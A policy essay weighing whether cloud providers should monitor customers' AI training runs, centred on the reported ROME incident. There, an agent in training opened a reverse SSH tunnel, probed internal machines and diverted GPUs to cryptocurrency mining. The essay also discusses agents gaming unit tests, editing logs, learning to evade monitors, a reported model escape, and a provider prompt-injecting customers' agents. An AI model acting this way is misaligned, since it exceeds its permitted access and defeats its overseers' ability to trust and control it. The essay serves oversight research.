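# Should Cloud Providers Police Dangerous Behavior in Customers' AI Training Runs?

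## Renting computers to train AI agents, and the rules that come with them

Cloud computing providers rent customers the use of computers in their data centers over a network. Policy papers also call them "compute providers." The industry calls the largest ones, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, hyperscalers. Newer, smaller firms that mainly rent out AI chips, such as CoreWeave, are called neoclouds.

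Most developers of AI models train them on rented machines. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it does better at some task, and a training run is one continuous process of adjustment on a set of computers. More and more of these runs produce agents, which are models that act through tools, for example by running code or opening network connections. An agent can therefore do damage during training, before anyone releases it. Providers already watch their networks for cryptocurrency mining, attacks and other abuse, so they may notice the damage before the developer does. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that during the training of an agent on Alibaba Cloud, the provider's firewall gave the first sign that the agent was mining cryptocurrency and opening an outside connection.

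Whether cloud providers should deliberately police customers' training runs, as a safety layer independent of the developer, depends a good deal on who runs each part of the training and on what the customer has agreed to in the contract.

### How an agent learns on rented machines

In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error, and the developer's software repeatedly adjusts it toward actions that earn a higher score. *Let It Flow* describes a complete system for this kind of training and an agent model, ROME, trained with it.

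Each round of training begins with a rollout, in which the model attempts a task, such as fixing a software bug. The model writes an action as text, such as a command to open a file. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep the agent's actions from reaching anything outside it, runs the command and returns the output, which the model uses to produce its next action. This repeats for many turns until the episode ends, and the record of the exchange is called a trajectory. A scoring program then reduces the trajectory to one number, the reward. For coding tasks, the reward is usually based on unit tests, short programs that check whether the code does what it should. The training software adjusts the model's weights based on the rewards and sends the new weights back to the machines that do the rollouts, where the loop starts again.

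Rollouts take up most of the training time. The *Let It Flow* team cites earlier work that puts them at roughly 70 percent of the total cost, and a rollout for an agent can last hundreds of seconds. The team's sandbox software can keep tens of thousands of environments open at once, and ROME's training drew on more than a million trajectories. So for much of such a run, the rented machines are executing commands that a half-trained model wrote, and there are too many for anyone to read.

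The developer, the ROME team, built nearly all of this training loop, including the software that updates the weights, manages the sandboxes, and assembles what the model reads at each turn. It also set the network limits. A small proxy program controls each sandbox's outbound traffic (connections that start inside the rented computers and go to other systems), and every sandbox can have its own policy. Alibaba Cloud supplied machines and a managed firewall.

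How the provider and customer divide the work depends on what the customer rents. Google Cloud, for example, offers bare metal, virtual machines and a managed platform for building models and agents. With bare metal, the customer gets a whole physical server and installs all the software on it. A virtual machine is a share of a physical server, which the provider divides using software called a hypervisor. With a managed service, the customer supplies data and settings, and the provider's software runs the job.

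| Layer | Bare machine | Virtual machine | Managed training service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building, power, physical network | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Hypervisor | Usually none | Provider | Provider |
| Operating system | Developer | Developer | Provider |
| Training software | Developer | Developer | Provider, wholly or in part |
| Sandboxes and their network limits | Developer | Developer | Varies |
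| Tasks, data and scoring rules | Developer | Developer | Developer |

A developer that writes its own training software, as the ROME team did, will generally want a bare or virtual machine. In both cases, the developer is responsible for the sandbox that is supposed to contain the agent. The provider controls the infrastructure the sandbox runs on and the network around it.

### Three kinds of dangerous behavior

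"Dangerous behavior in training" can mean at least three things, and a provider stands in a different position toward each.

- (a) The agent acts on systems outside its sandbox. It probes an internal network, connects to a stranger's server, or puts the rented chips to work mining cryptocurrency.
- (b) The agent cheats or deceives inside the sandbox. It finds a way to pass the tests without doing the task, or hides what it did.
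- (c) The developer is deliberately training something harmful, such as a model meant to break into other people's computers.

The ROME team encountered outside action (a) when its agent mined cryptocurrency and opened connections without being instructed to do either. This kind of action leaves traces on the provider's machines and networks, and the people it hurts may have no relation to the developer.

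Cheating inside the sandbox (b) is a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, because the model learns whatever the scoring program rewards. *Let It Flow* warns that a brittle test script can give a flawed solution a high score, and that the agent then learns to exploit the weakness. To address this, the team put its training data through a series of filters: rule-based checks, a language model as judge, a re-run of each solution in a sandbox, and human experts who inspected a sample. These filters require the tasks, tests and trajectories, which the developer has but a provider of bare or virtual machines ordinarily does not. An agent can also game a unit test without sending any unusual traffic.

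Harmful training on purpose (c) differs from both because the developer intends the harm, so warning the developer achieves little. It is also hard to distinguish from training meant to make a model safer. After the mining incident, the ROME team built a system that planted hijacked instructions, malicious files and booby-trapped tools in otherwise ordinary tasks, then prepared examples of safe conduct on which to train the model. Someone who found all this attack material without knowing its protective purpose could easily mistake the run for (c).

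### Five things a provider might do

"Policing" needs the same treatment. A provider that polices a customer's run might do any of the following.

1. Detecting: it collects signals from its machines and network and looks for signs of abuse.
2. Notifying the customer: it tells the developer what it found and leaves the remedy to the developer.
3. Restricting traffic: it blocks particular connections while the machines keep running.
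4. Suspending the account: it cuts off the developer's access to the machines, and the run stops.
5. Reporting to authorities: it passes what it knows to the police or a regulator.

Someone may well favor the first two of these and oppose the rest. A mistaken notice wastes some hours of an engineer's time, but a mistaken suspension can idle a large cluster, and a mistaken report can lead to an investigation of a developer who did nothing wrong. In the ROME case, the firewall's alerts were enough, because the team itself went through its logs and traced the traffic to the agent.

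### What the contracts forbid

The provider's authority to do any of this comes from its acceptable use policy, the part of a cloud contract that lists what customers may not do and lets the provider act on violations. Examples from two hyperscalers and a neocloud show how much such policies vary.

Google Cloud revised its acceptable use policy in 2026. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a much shorter policy (AWS, 2021), which it supplements with service terms last updated in May 2026 (AWS, 2026). CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2021) is the most detailed of the three on network conduct. Google Cloud's rule on cryptocurrency mining is in its terms of service, not its acceptable use policy. According to a machine-written summary of the October 12, 2026 terms by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, customers may not mine without prior written approval, and Google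 may suspend a customer who fails to correct a policy violation within 24 hours.

| Subject | Google Cloud | AWS | CoreWeave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cryptocurrency mining | Forbidden without written approval | Forbidden | Forbidden without explicit written permission |
| Unauthorized access | Specific ban protects Google's own services and equipment; general bans on illegal acts cover the rest | Ban on violating the security of any network, computer or device | Same breadth, and names probing and scanning |
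| Network abuse | Spam, malware, disruption of Google's services | Spam, and harm to the availability of any system | Connections without the other side's permission, flooding, open proxies, Tor exit nodes |
| Time to fix a violation before suspension | 24 hours | Two business days, with exceptions | None promised |
| Unintended violations | No clause | No clause, but the customer's precautions may count | Provider may suspend all the same |
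| AI agents | Policy applies to the use of agents, as Google defines them | No clause | No clause |

The rule on cryptocurrency mining is the easiest of these to apply to an agent, because nobody has to establish motive or harm. Mining is legal in most places, but the providers ban or restrict it, and an agent that mines on an AWS machine puts its developer in breach whether or not anyone lost money.

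The providers' rules on unauthorized access are less uniform. CoreWeave forbids an agent from scanning an outside company's servers for weaknesses, even if it gets no further. AWS would have to decide whether the scan alone violated anyone's "security, integrity, or availability". Google Cloud's specific access clause would not apply, because it covers Google's own services and equipment, so Google would have to rely on its ban on violating the legal rights of others or on illegal activity.

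CoreWeave's network clause goes to the other extreme, barring customers from connecting to any user, host or network without "express permission to communicate with them". Read literally, this would prohibit an agent from downloading a public web page. CoreWeave presumably doesn't enforce it that way, but the wording lets it treat almost any unexplained outbound connection as a violation.

None of the three policies has a clause that covers cheating inside the sandbox, so an agent that fakes a test result deceives its developer without breaking the cloud provider's rules. Deliberately harmful training falls under the general bans on illegal activity, and CoreWeave also bans software that may damage or intercept other systems. CoreWeave requires prior written consent for "any security or malware research" on its services. On a plain reading, this requirement would have covered the ROME team's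 protective exercise with malicious files if the team had run it on CoreWeave.

### Whose act is it when the agent does it?

Acceptable use policies are written to govern what people do. Google Cloud and AWS prohibit customers from using their services for certain purposes or allowing others to do so. These rules are hard to apply when an agent in training opens a connection nobody asked for, because the developer did not choose the act and the agent is hardly a third party or an end user.

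CoreWeave's policy comes closest to settling the matter. The customer is responsible for anyone who uses the account, with or without permission, and CoreWeave may suspend service "even if a violation is committed unintentionally or without the Customer's authorization". The policy dates from September 2021 and was more likely written with stolen passwords in mind than agents, but it works for agents too. AWS leaves more room for judgment, because it may consider the customer's processes for preventing or removing prohibited activity when deciding whether a violation has occurred. A developer with tight network limits on each sandbox could cite them as evidence of such processes.

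Only Google Cloud has written about agents. By mid-October 2026, its policy included a paragraph applying the rules to the use of "Agentic AI Services or AI Agents", with a link to examples. The version that Google Cloud (2026) adopted on February 9 had no such paragraph. ConductAtlas recorded a parallel change in the terms of service in October, which extended the restrictions on mining and several other activities to AI agents. The policy change is narrower than it may sound, because the paragraph refers to Google's own definitions and describes its examples as covering "those offerings", wording that fits agent products on Google's platform. It does not mention models that customers are still training with their own software on rented chips. None of the three policies has a clause that specifically addresses an agent's unintended acts during training.

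That gap probably matters less than it seems to, because providers can act under their general clauses and can choose when to do so.

### Rights to act, and how providers use them

All three companies may suspend a customer who breaks the rules. AWS may also investigate any suspected violation and disable access to the content or resource involved. Its service terms require customers to supply information that AWS reasonably requests to verify compliance, and to help trace the source of problems. This could help with agents, because a provider that cannot see inside a run can still ask the developer to explain it. CoreWeave may block or intercept traffic, and only its acceptable use policy expressly provides for reporting suspected crimes, including customer information, to law enforcement or regulators.

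Providers are not required to use these powers. CoreWeave reserves the right, "but has no obligation", to investigate, and says nothing in the policy obliges it to act in any given case. Under these documents, providers do not promise developers that they will catch a runaway agent.

The notice periods were designed for human customers. When AWS finds content that breaks its terms, it notifies the customer and may step in if the customer hasn't removed the content after two business days. Rollouts take minutes, and if one lasts 500 seconds, each sandbox the developer has open could run about 345 in a row in 48 hours. AWS can skip the wait for illegal content, for content that may disrupt or threaten its services, or under a legal or government order. An agent attacking AWS would surely qualify, but one quietly mining cryptocurrency on chips its own developer is paying for fits those exceptions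 less well.

People outside the contract can also prompt an investigation by reporting abuse to the provider. AWS's Trust & Safety team takes these reports and asks for network logs with the addresses, ports and times involved. It tells the person who complained when it has finished investigating, but doesn't share the details. Someone harmed by an agent's actions outside its training environment could therefore report them to the developer's provider without knowing who the developer is.

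How a provider responds to a violation depends heavily on the customer. The fullest account is CloudPundit's *Are B2B cloud service agreements safe?*, a January 2021 post by an industry analyst who once ran an internet provider's abuse department. It is old and reflects one practitioner's experience, but there is little better evidence because providers rarely publicize enforcement. According to the analyst, providers do little or no vetting of customers who click through a standard online contract, and may suspend them at once, sometimes automatically. When a customer has negotiated an enterprise agreement, providers usually assume the violation was an accident. They explain the problem, offer help and often exempt the customer from automated enforcement, but they still insist on a fix and may suspend the customer after repeated violations. The analyst says AWS normally acts only against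 the machines involved in the violation.

CloudPundit's examples of accidental breaches include a customer's virtual machine that an attacker has hijacked and added to a botnet, a network of hijacked machines. This is probably the nearest precedent for an agent that misbehaves in training. The customer did not intend the act, the machine is endangering others, and the provider wants to stop it without losing the account. If providers treated training runs the same way, they would phone a large developer with a negotiated contract, but might switch off the machines of a small one paying by credit card.

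### Hosted models are a different arrangement

Providers also sell access to finished models that run on their own systems. The customer sends a prompt and receives a response, but has no direct access to the machine. The provider does much more than monitor traffic here, because the text passes through software it operates.

Google Cloud runs automated classifiers on most of its own models to look for abuse. If a classifier flags something suspicious, Google may log the customer's prompts, keep them for up to 90 days, and have authorized employees assess them. Those employees may ask the customer for an explanation. Google can suspend customers from the AI platform or from Google Cloud services for severe or repeated abuse, or for failing to deal with the problem. Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt from this logging by default, which is similar to the leniency that CloudPundit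 found for large accounts.

Google applies stricter rules to powerful models from other companies that it designates as "Advanced AI", including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and several OpenAI GPT models. Google keeps logs of every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's maker run automated tools over the logs. Some makers offer an exemption, which they must approve. To use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, a customer must agree to share the logged data with Anthropic. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also forbids generating certain content, such as material that facilitates violent extremism. AWS similarly limits automated abuse detection to services that draw on Bedrock, its platform for hosted models, and applies its Responsible AI Policy to the AI services it provides.

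Providers cannot screen a training run on a rented bare or virtual machine the way they screen requests to a hosted model, because the prompts and responses pass between programs that the developer installed, and the provider has no classifier in the path. A single project can involve both arrangements, as the ROME system shows. *Let It Flow* reports that the team drew some of its early training examples from stronger models, including Claude, and a developer who obtains such a model through Google Cloud would be subject to the logging rules. During reinforcement learning, however, a proxy intercepted every request that the agent's software made to a model and could send it to the developer's own machines, so the text that would have revealed what the agent was about to do never had to pass through a hosted service.

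## The case for policing: providers as an outside safety layer

The case for having cloud providers police training runs leans heavily on the ROME incident.

### What happened on Alibaba Cloud

Early one morning, the ROME team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall had flagged a burst of security-policy violations from the team's training servers. A managed firewall is a traffic filter that the provider runs for the customer, and it raises an alert or drops a connection that matches one of its rules. *Let It Flow* describes the alerts as severe, some for attempts to probe or reach machines on the internal network and others for traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The training curves, the graphs a developer uses to see whether a model is improving, had not alerted anyone to the problem.

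The team first treated this as an ordinary security fault, such as misconfigured rules for outbound traffic or a break-in by an outsider. But the violations kept recurring across several runs, with no clear pattern in time. So the team compared the timestamps on the firewall alerts with its own logs of what the agent did in each training episode. The strange traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code, and according to the logs, the agent initiated the steps that led to it. The task prompts had not asked for any of this, nor did the tasks require it.

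In the most striking episode, the agent opened and used a reverse SSH tunnel from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. SSH is a standard encrypted protocol for controlling a computer remotely. Firewalls usually block incoming connections but allow outgoing ones. In a reverse tunnel, the inside machine makes the outgoing connection and the outside machine can then send traffic back through it, so the ban on incoming connections gives little protection. The agent also diverted some of the GPUs (the chips that do the training) to mining cryptocurrency, which exposed the team to legal trouble and raised its costs.

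The team calls these acts "instrumental side effects" of letting an agent use tools under reinforcement learning. On this reading, training rewarded the agent for finishing tasks, and in the process the agent learned behaviors that nobody had meant to reward. That may be right, but the published account has too little detail to check it. The account is about two paragraphs long and omits the dates, the number of episodes, the amount mined and the identity of the machine at the far end of the tunnel.

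The team then pooled its logs from the whole dataset and sorted the problems into three groups. "Safety and security" covers harmful acts, whether the agent starts them itself or a malicious input induces them. "Controllability" means staying within the limits people set, and "trustworthiness" means leaving an honest record that people can audit. The team drew on this analysis to create the booby-trapped training tasks. In one, the agent is halfway through editing code when something nudges it to change protected system files as a shortcut.

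Outsiders know about this because the developer wrote it up. The paper appeared in December 2025 and the team revised it in January, according to The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say*. Axios covered it in March in *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), and neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to its requests for comment.

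### The argument, premise by premise

Supporters of a larger role for providers put the case in different ways, but it comes down to five premises:

1. Developers miss dangerous behavior in their own runs, or have reasons to overlook it.
2. Providers control the point where an agent's acts leave the developer's machines.
3. Providers already run detectors at that point.
4. One provider covers many developers.
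5. A provider can cut off access.

The incident is good evidence that developers miss problems. The ROME team was competent and could restrict each sandbox's network access, but traffic still got out. The team doesn't say whether the restrictions failed or were too loose at the time.

The evidence that developers have reasons to ignore dangerous behavior is weaker and mostly concerns incentives. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest case for using providers in AI regulation. It points out that oversight often relies on AI companies' own reports, and that these companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. A developer who halts a run to investigate something odd also loses expensive machine time. Oversight can also weaken without such incentives. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews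 with 14 practitioners in security, investigation and AI safety, reports that as agents prove useful, people review their work less critically and lose track of what the agents have done. That finding concerns agents already in use inside organizations, but the developer of a large training run is hardly better placed to keep track.

The second premise, about position, follows mostly from how networks work. If an agent on a rented machine attacks a stranger's server over the internet, the traffic has to cross the provider's network first. Bollinger and colleagues rated twelve kinds of trace that outsiders could use to detect AI systems that have escaped human control. One was an AI system making unexpected outside connections or copying itself across infrastructure. They rated this trace highly valuable but hard to monitor from public sources, and much easier to monitor with regulatory access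 to private data. They also note that the companies that can see infrastructure traces, including cloud providers, are not the ones now monitoring for AI safety risks.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that many compute providers already monitor their systems but may not see an agent's downstream effects. A provider's records might show that a training server connected to a bank, but not what the agent did after logging in.

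Heim and colleagues note that providers already collect data for billing, maintenance, legal obligations, and finding fraud and abuse. A provider that wanted to look for runaway agents could therefore start with equipment and staff it already pays for, though this does not establish how well that equipment works on training runs.

The fourth premise is that a regulator can reach many AI developers through a few cloud providers, because each provider typically serves several developers. Heim and colleagues compare this with banking, where governments rely on banks to watch for money laundering, and observe that far fewer companies can host the largest AI projects than can hold deposits. Supporters could add that, even without regulators, a provider that has learned to recognize one customer's runaway agent can write a detection rule that protects all its other customers. A developer that has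 had such an accident may well keep quiet about it.

The power to cut access matters because few other means of containment exist. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, observes that extensive work exists on preventing AI systems from escaping human control, but very little on what to do once one has. A cloud provider can at least switch off its own machines. However, the ROME agent's tunnel led outside those machines, and if an agent had already copied itself through such a tunnel, suspending the developer's account would not stop the copy.

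### What independence adds

The premises give a reason to use providers as additional observers. Calling them an *independent* safety layer is a stronger claim, and "independent" can mean several things here.

One technical advantage is that the provider's alarm runs on equipment the agent can't easily reach. The ROME paper lists log manipulation among the deceptive behaviors to train away. An agent with enough privileges on a virtual machine could edit the logs stored there, but it could not edit the traffic records on the provider's network without also breaking into the provider's systems.

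The provider's alarm also sits outside the training loop. If a developer builds its own monitor and lowers the agent's reward whenever the monitor goes off, the agent may learn to stop misbehaving, or it may learn to misbehave in ways the monitor doesn't catch. Training gives the agent no such incentive to evade an alarm that never affects the reward. This advantage is easy to lose, because a conscientious developer will want to use the provider's alerts to improve the agent. The ROME team did this to some extent when it built training tasks in response to the incident. That was probably right, but it makes the absence of firewall alerts afterwards somewhat weaker evidence that the agent is behaving well.

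The provider is also organizationally independent, since it is a different company with different interests. If an agent attacks a third party, the complaints go to the provider whose IP addresses the attack came from. This gives the provider a reason to stop an attack even when the developer would rather finish the run, although it also has a reason not to, because the developer is paying for the machines.

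Finally, there is statistical independence, which determines how much safety the second layer actually buys. Suppose that a developer misses 20 percent of dangerous episodes and a provider misses 50 percent. (These numbers are invented for illustration.) If the two fail independently of each other, both miss

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1,

or 10 percent of episodes, and the provider has halved the danger. But if the provider misses every episode that the developer misses, both still miss 20 percent, and the provider has added nothing, even though it catches half of all episodes. If it happens to catch everything the developer misses, the combined figure falls to zero.

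So the important number is how often the provider catches episodes that the developer missed, not its overall detection rate. There is some reason for optimism about acts that leave the sandbox, because the developer looks mainly at rewards and transcripts, while the provider looks at traffic. There is almost no reason for optimism about an agent that cheats on its unit tests, even if the provider's firewall is good at catching cryptocurrency miners.

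### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues go beyond detection and want compute providers to have legal obligations. They describe four roles for providers. The table compares each role with the five responses a provider might make, from detecting to reporting, and includes Heim and colleagues' 2024 view of what was feasible.

| Role | What the provider does | Responses involved | Feasibility in 2024 |
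| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protects models, data and machines against theft and attack | Detecting, restricting traffic; notifying follows naturally | Adequate against opportunists, not against expert, well-funded attackers |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level records of who used how much computing power | Detecting, in a passive way; reporting when the law requires it | High |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and whether their computing matches what they declared | Detecting; questioning the customer; reporting suspected violations | Likely for identity, type of work and scale; not for details of code or data |
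| Enforcer | Slows, limits or ends a customer's access to computing | Suspending, or milder limits; reporting | High for a whole account; not yet possible for a particular model |

Suppose a developer must notify the government before training a model above a certain size. As record keeper, the provider logs how many chips the developer used and for how long. As verifier, it compares those records with the developer's declaration. If they don't match, it may ask for an explanation or refer the case to a regulator. As enforcer, it may withhold the machines until the developer complies.

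The paper deliberately separates verification from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of information from the police, without having verified anything, or it might find a violation that calls for something milder than a cutoff. According to the paper, providers could also act without any new law, by adding rules on AI development to their terms of service.

The ROME firewall is an example of a provider acting as a securer, protecting the customer rather than checking on it as a verifier would. Few developers would object to a provider that warns them about strange traffic from their own servers. The incident therefore most directly supports the least controversial of the four roles, and gives much less support to the other three.

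Heim and colleagues describe providers as a "first line of detection," but they want providers to detect violations of a regulatory regime, such as an undeclared training run. An agent that mines cryptocurrency doesn't violate that kind of rule. Their closest example to the ROME case is an enforcement action in which a provider disables an AI system whose activity is undesirable or uncontrollable, such as one that spreads like a computer worm. By their assessment, though, a provider can't yet act against a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. It can shut down the account, but that also stops the other sandboxes. Blocking a single connection is a useful intermediate option because the provider only needs to know where the traffic is going.

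Their proposal also has a different target. It covers frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and uses the amount of computing to decide which customers deserve attention. Their main example is the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That threshold was 10^26 operations. ROME is much smaller. The Block gives it about 3 billion parameters active at any one time, out of 30 billion, and the team put it through roughly 800 billion tokens (word fragments) of additional training before the later stages. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token, which gives

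6 × (3 × 10^9) × (8 × 10^11) ≈ 1.4 × 10^22 operations,

or about one seven-thousandth of the threshold. Reinforcement learning and the original training of the underlying model would add to this, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

A scheme limited to frontier runs would not have covered the run its supporters most like to cite. They can fairly answer that ordinary abuse detection needs no threshold. Alibaba Cloud's firewall didn't need information about the model's size, or even about whether anyone was training one. But this answer supports better firewalls for everybody and gives little support to a special regime for large developers.

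*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a paper about military AI, treats the four roles as sources of risk. A record keeper can become the only source of truth, one that nobody can check, and an enforcer can refuse a disputed order. The paper is about states that come to depend on providers, but a small developer may also have no way to contest a provider's traffic log if that log is the only evidence of an attack. Heim and colleagues accept that providers would themselves need regulating, and suggest spot checks and possibly licenses.

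### Proposals for visibility and incident reports

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) examines three measures for finding out what AI agents are doing: identifiers that mark an action as an agent's, real-time monitoring that flags bad behavior, and activity logs for working out afterwards what went wrong. These are mostly jobs for the company that serves the agent to users, because it can already see the agent's inputs and outputs.

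Compute providers have a role when users run agents themselves on rented machines. A provider could look for deployments large enough to matter and, if they seem to involve agents, ask the customer for proof that it has taken visibility measures. Of the five responses, this is detection followed by a question to the customer, and does not by itself involve blocking, suspension or a report to the police.

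Chan and colleagues write about agents in use, partly because, they argue, the scope and severity of an agent's effects may not be apparent during development. The ROME incident is a reason to consider extending their measures to training, since that agent opened a tunnel to the outside world during training. A provider could ask anyone renting a large cluster for agent training to show that each sandbox has network limits and that the developer keeps logs. The ROME team could probably have shown both, which suggests that such proof would be limited evidence of safety. Chan and colleagues don't call for immediate adoption of their measures, and they warn that providers who watch deployments could infer sensitive things about customers.

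Other proposals concern what happens after an alarm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes a system in which agents and other parties file incident reports, filters remove the spurious ones, and analysts review the rest. Provider alerts would be an obvious source of reports, though the paper focuses on agents reporting what other agents do. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) covers the evidence investigators would need and recommends that developers store complete logs of an agent's inputs and outputs, including those of each software component around the model, for a default period that they can extend if an investigation requires it. This recommendation doesn't require anything from the cloud provider, but it would preserve the kind of records used to solve the ROME case.

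Bollinger and colleagues come closest to proposing an outside alarm. They want structured data-sharing between infrastructure providers and independent monitors, with sustained funding from outside the AI industry. This would involve detecting and reporting, but the reports would go to a monitoring body and not necessarily to the police. They acknowledge that their methods are exploratory and that nobody has validated them on a real loss-of-control incident.

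A legal duty for providers to raise the alarm would also depart from recent practice. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI both address loss of control, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) note, but through obligations on developers. Interest in other actors has grown since July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) treats this as the first publicly known case of its kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* argues that this and similar incidents deserve sustained attention from policymakers and developers, and potentially from "the internet ecosystem as a whole." It raises monitoring and disclosure as open questions and does not assign cloud providers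 a specific duty.

There is a good deal of support for having providers detect and report problems. Of these proposals, only the one by Heim and colleagues gives providers a clear role in cutting customers off.

### How far the incident supports the argument

The ROME case is the best real example supporters have, but several of its features made an outside alarm work better than it might elsewhere.

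The provider and the developer belonged to the same corporate group. The Block describes ROME's makers as research teams within Alibaba's AI efforts. The firewall caught what the team's own tools hadn't, so the case demonstrates technical independence, but not organizational independence. We don't know how Alibaba Cloud would have treated an unrelated customer, or whether that customer would have called an urgent meeting over its alert.

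Supporters can reply that a firewall rule matches traffic the same way no matter who owns the server. That seems right for detection but is less convincing for reporting, where interests matter more. Heim and colleagues concede that when the provider and the developer are one firm or close partners, they have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting." They name Google, which builds its own data centers, and the partnerships of OpenAI with Microsoft and of Anthropic with Amazon. Their remedies are extra outside scrutiny, protection for whistleblowers, rules that keep providers at arm's length from their customers, and perhaps antitrust action. All of these would have to come from outside the provider, so using providers as a safety layer is still possible but is a bigger project than switching on some alerts.

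Mining is also easy to detect because providers have fought it for years and know what its traffic looks like. But a rule written in advance would not catch an agent that did something new.

The firewall flagged attempts to reach internal machines as well as mining-like traffic, and such attempts are suspicious whatever the agent's purpose. An agent that wants money, data or more computing power will often have to use the same few routes as a human intruder, and firewalls already guard those. The SSH tunnel complicates this argument. The team lists internal probing and mining-like traffic among the alerts but describes the tunnel separately, without specifying whether the firewall flagged it or the team found it later in its own logs. Engineers use SSH tunnels for legitimate work every day, so the firewall may have missed this one, and it may have been the most dangerous thing the agent did.

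The alert went to the customer, who fixed the problem. Of the five responses, the incident shows the value of detecting and notifying. It does not directly support suspending accounts or reporting developers to the authorities, and one could even take it as evidence that neither is necessary.

Supporters of stronger measures have two answers. First, the violations recurred across several runs. Because the team initially misread the alerts, the agent kept misbehaving after they were raised, and at least one tunnel worked for some time. Automatic blocking might have prevented that. Second, this developer had strong reasons to cooperate, since the mining used up chips the team needed and the probing threatened its own group's network. A developer whose agent harmed only strangers would be much less affected. Both answers have some force, but the first supports restricting traffic rather than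 suspension, and the ROME case provides no evidence about the kind of developer the second describes.

The most serious difficulty is that the firewall's alerts could have been caused by a faulty setting, an intruder or an AI agent. The team guessed wrong at first and found the cause only from the developer's logs. A provider acting alone would probably have concluded that someone had hacked the servers and advised the team to change its passwords.

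The supporters' reply seems to me mostly successful when the goal is to stop immediate harm. A stranger whose server is under attack doesn't care whether an agent or a criminal is responsible, and a provider can block the connection without finding out. The firewall's timestamped alerts also pointed the team to the trajectories that mattered, which it would otherwise have had little reason to pick out. But to judge whether a training run is dangerous, and not just a server, a provider needs information that the developer holds.

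Alibaba Cloud has shown a poor way for a provider to get information about customers' AI agents. At the start of December 2026, a customer found that the company's official command-line tool was answering routine requests with 7,153 bytes of text meant for the AI agent making them. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the text asked the agent to send back the computer's login name, the user's email address, and the agent's model, task, instructions, limits and tools. Alibaba Cloud said a high rate of calls had triggered a control against automated abuse. It promised to stop returning such prompts and to use countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

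This customer was not training a model, and there is no sign that any agent handed over the data. Still, the provider faced much the same problem as in the ROME case. It could measure the traffic but not its purpose, and it tried to learn the purpose by questioning the agent without its owner's knowledge. A provider that sees a suspicious training run on its network could instead question the developer, as AWS's service terms already allow, and include the timestamps.

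## The case against: safety is the developer's job and the run is private

Opponents of policing could accept a cloud provider asking a developer about strange traffic. They object to the provider going further by looking inside the run to find out what the agent is doing and deciding whether training may continue. In their view, the developer should control the agent and answer for any damage, because the developer built the sandbox, wrote the tasks and will profit from the model, while the provider only rents out machines.

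The large providers' own documents roughly follow this division. Under AWS's "shared responsibility" model, AWS handles the security *of* the cloud and customers handle security *in* the cloud, which makes a training sandbox the customer's responsibility. But the model only covers protecting the customer's system, and AWS's acceptable use policy lets it step in when that system attacks someone else. The documents therefore support opponents of provider policing less than they seem to, and the opponents' case rests on arguments about confidentiality, competence and the proper role of infrastructure companies.

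### Customers pay for privacy

A training run contains most of what makes an AI company valuable: the weights, the training data, the tasks, and scoring rules that may have taken months to get right. It may also contain personal data, for example if the developer trains on its users' conversations. Developers put all this on machines run by another company, sometimes one that builds competing models, on the understanding that the provider won't look.

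Trade-secret law gives developers another reason to keep their training runs private. In the United States, it protects information only if the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. If a developer lets a cloud company's staff browse its training code, a future opponent in court could argue that the developer failed to take those measures.

The best reply is that a provider can learn a lot without reading anything confidential. Heim and colleagues argue that it can tell the type and scale of a customer's work from the billing and hardware data it already holds. A firewall can also raise an alert without anyone opening the weights or the training data.

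This works for acts that reach outside the sandbox, but not for finer details, such as whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation. (Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing, which uses hardware encryption to hide a customer's data from the provider, will eventually let customers prove such details without revealing their other data.) Privacy is therefore a strong reason for providers not to read the run, but a fairly weak reason for them not to watch the network around it.

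### Only the developer knows what the agent was told to do

Suppose a training server scans 4,000 network addresses in ten minutes. If the agent's task was to fix a bug in a spreadsheet program, something has gone wrong. If the developer is training a model to find weaknesses in a test network, the scan may be what the task required, and the agent may have earned a reward for it. The provider sees the same traffic in both cases, and the task prompt that distinguishes them is in the developer's files.

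Even the ROME engineers, who had those files, misread the firewall's alerts at first.

The problem gets worse if dangerous episodes are rare. Imagine that a provider hosts 10,000 training runs and that in 20 of them the agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. The provider's detector flags 90 percent of those 20 runs and only 1 percent of the rest. (These numbers are made up, and the detector is probably better than a real one would be.) It then flags 18 dangerous runs and about 100 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

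18 / (18 + 100) ≈ 0.15.

A provider that suspended every flagged run would be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

Supporters of policing can reasonably answer that the provider should send the flag to the developer, who knows the task and can often dismiss a false alarm quickly. The agent's instructions also matter less for some acts than for others. Breaking into a stranger's server is unacceptable even if the developer's prompt asks for it, and mining cryptocurrency without permission breaks the cloud contract whatever the task was.

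The competence argument is therefore mainly an argument against automatic suspension. It also assumes that the developer is honest. A developer deliberately training a model to attack other people's computers still knows best what the agent was told to do, but it should not be the one to decide whether to suspend the run.

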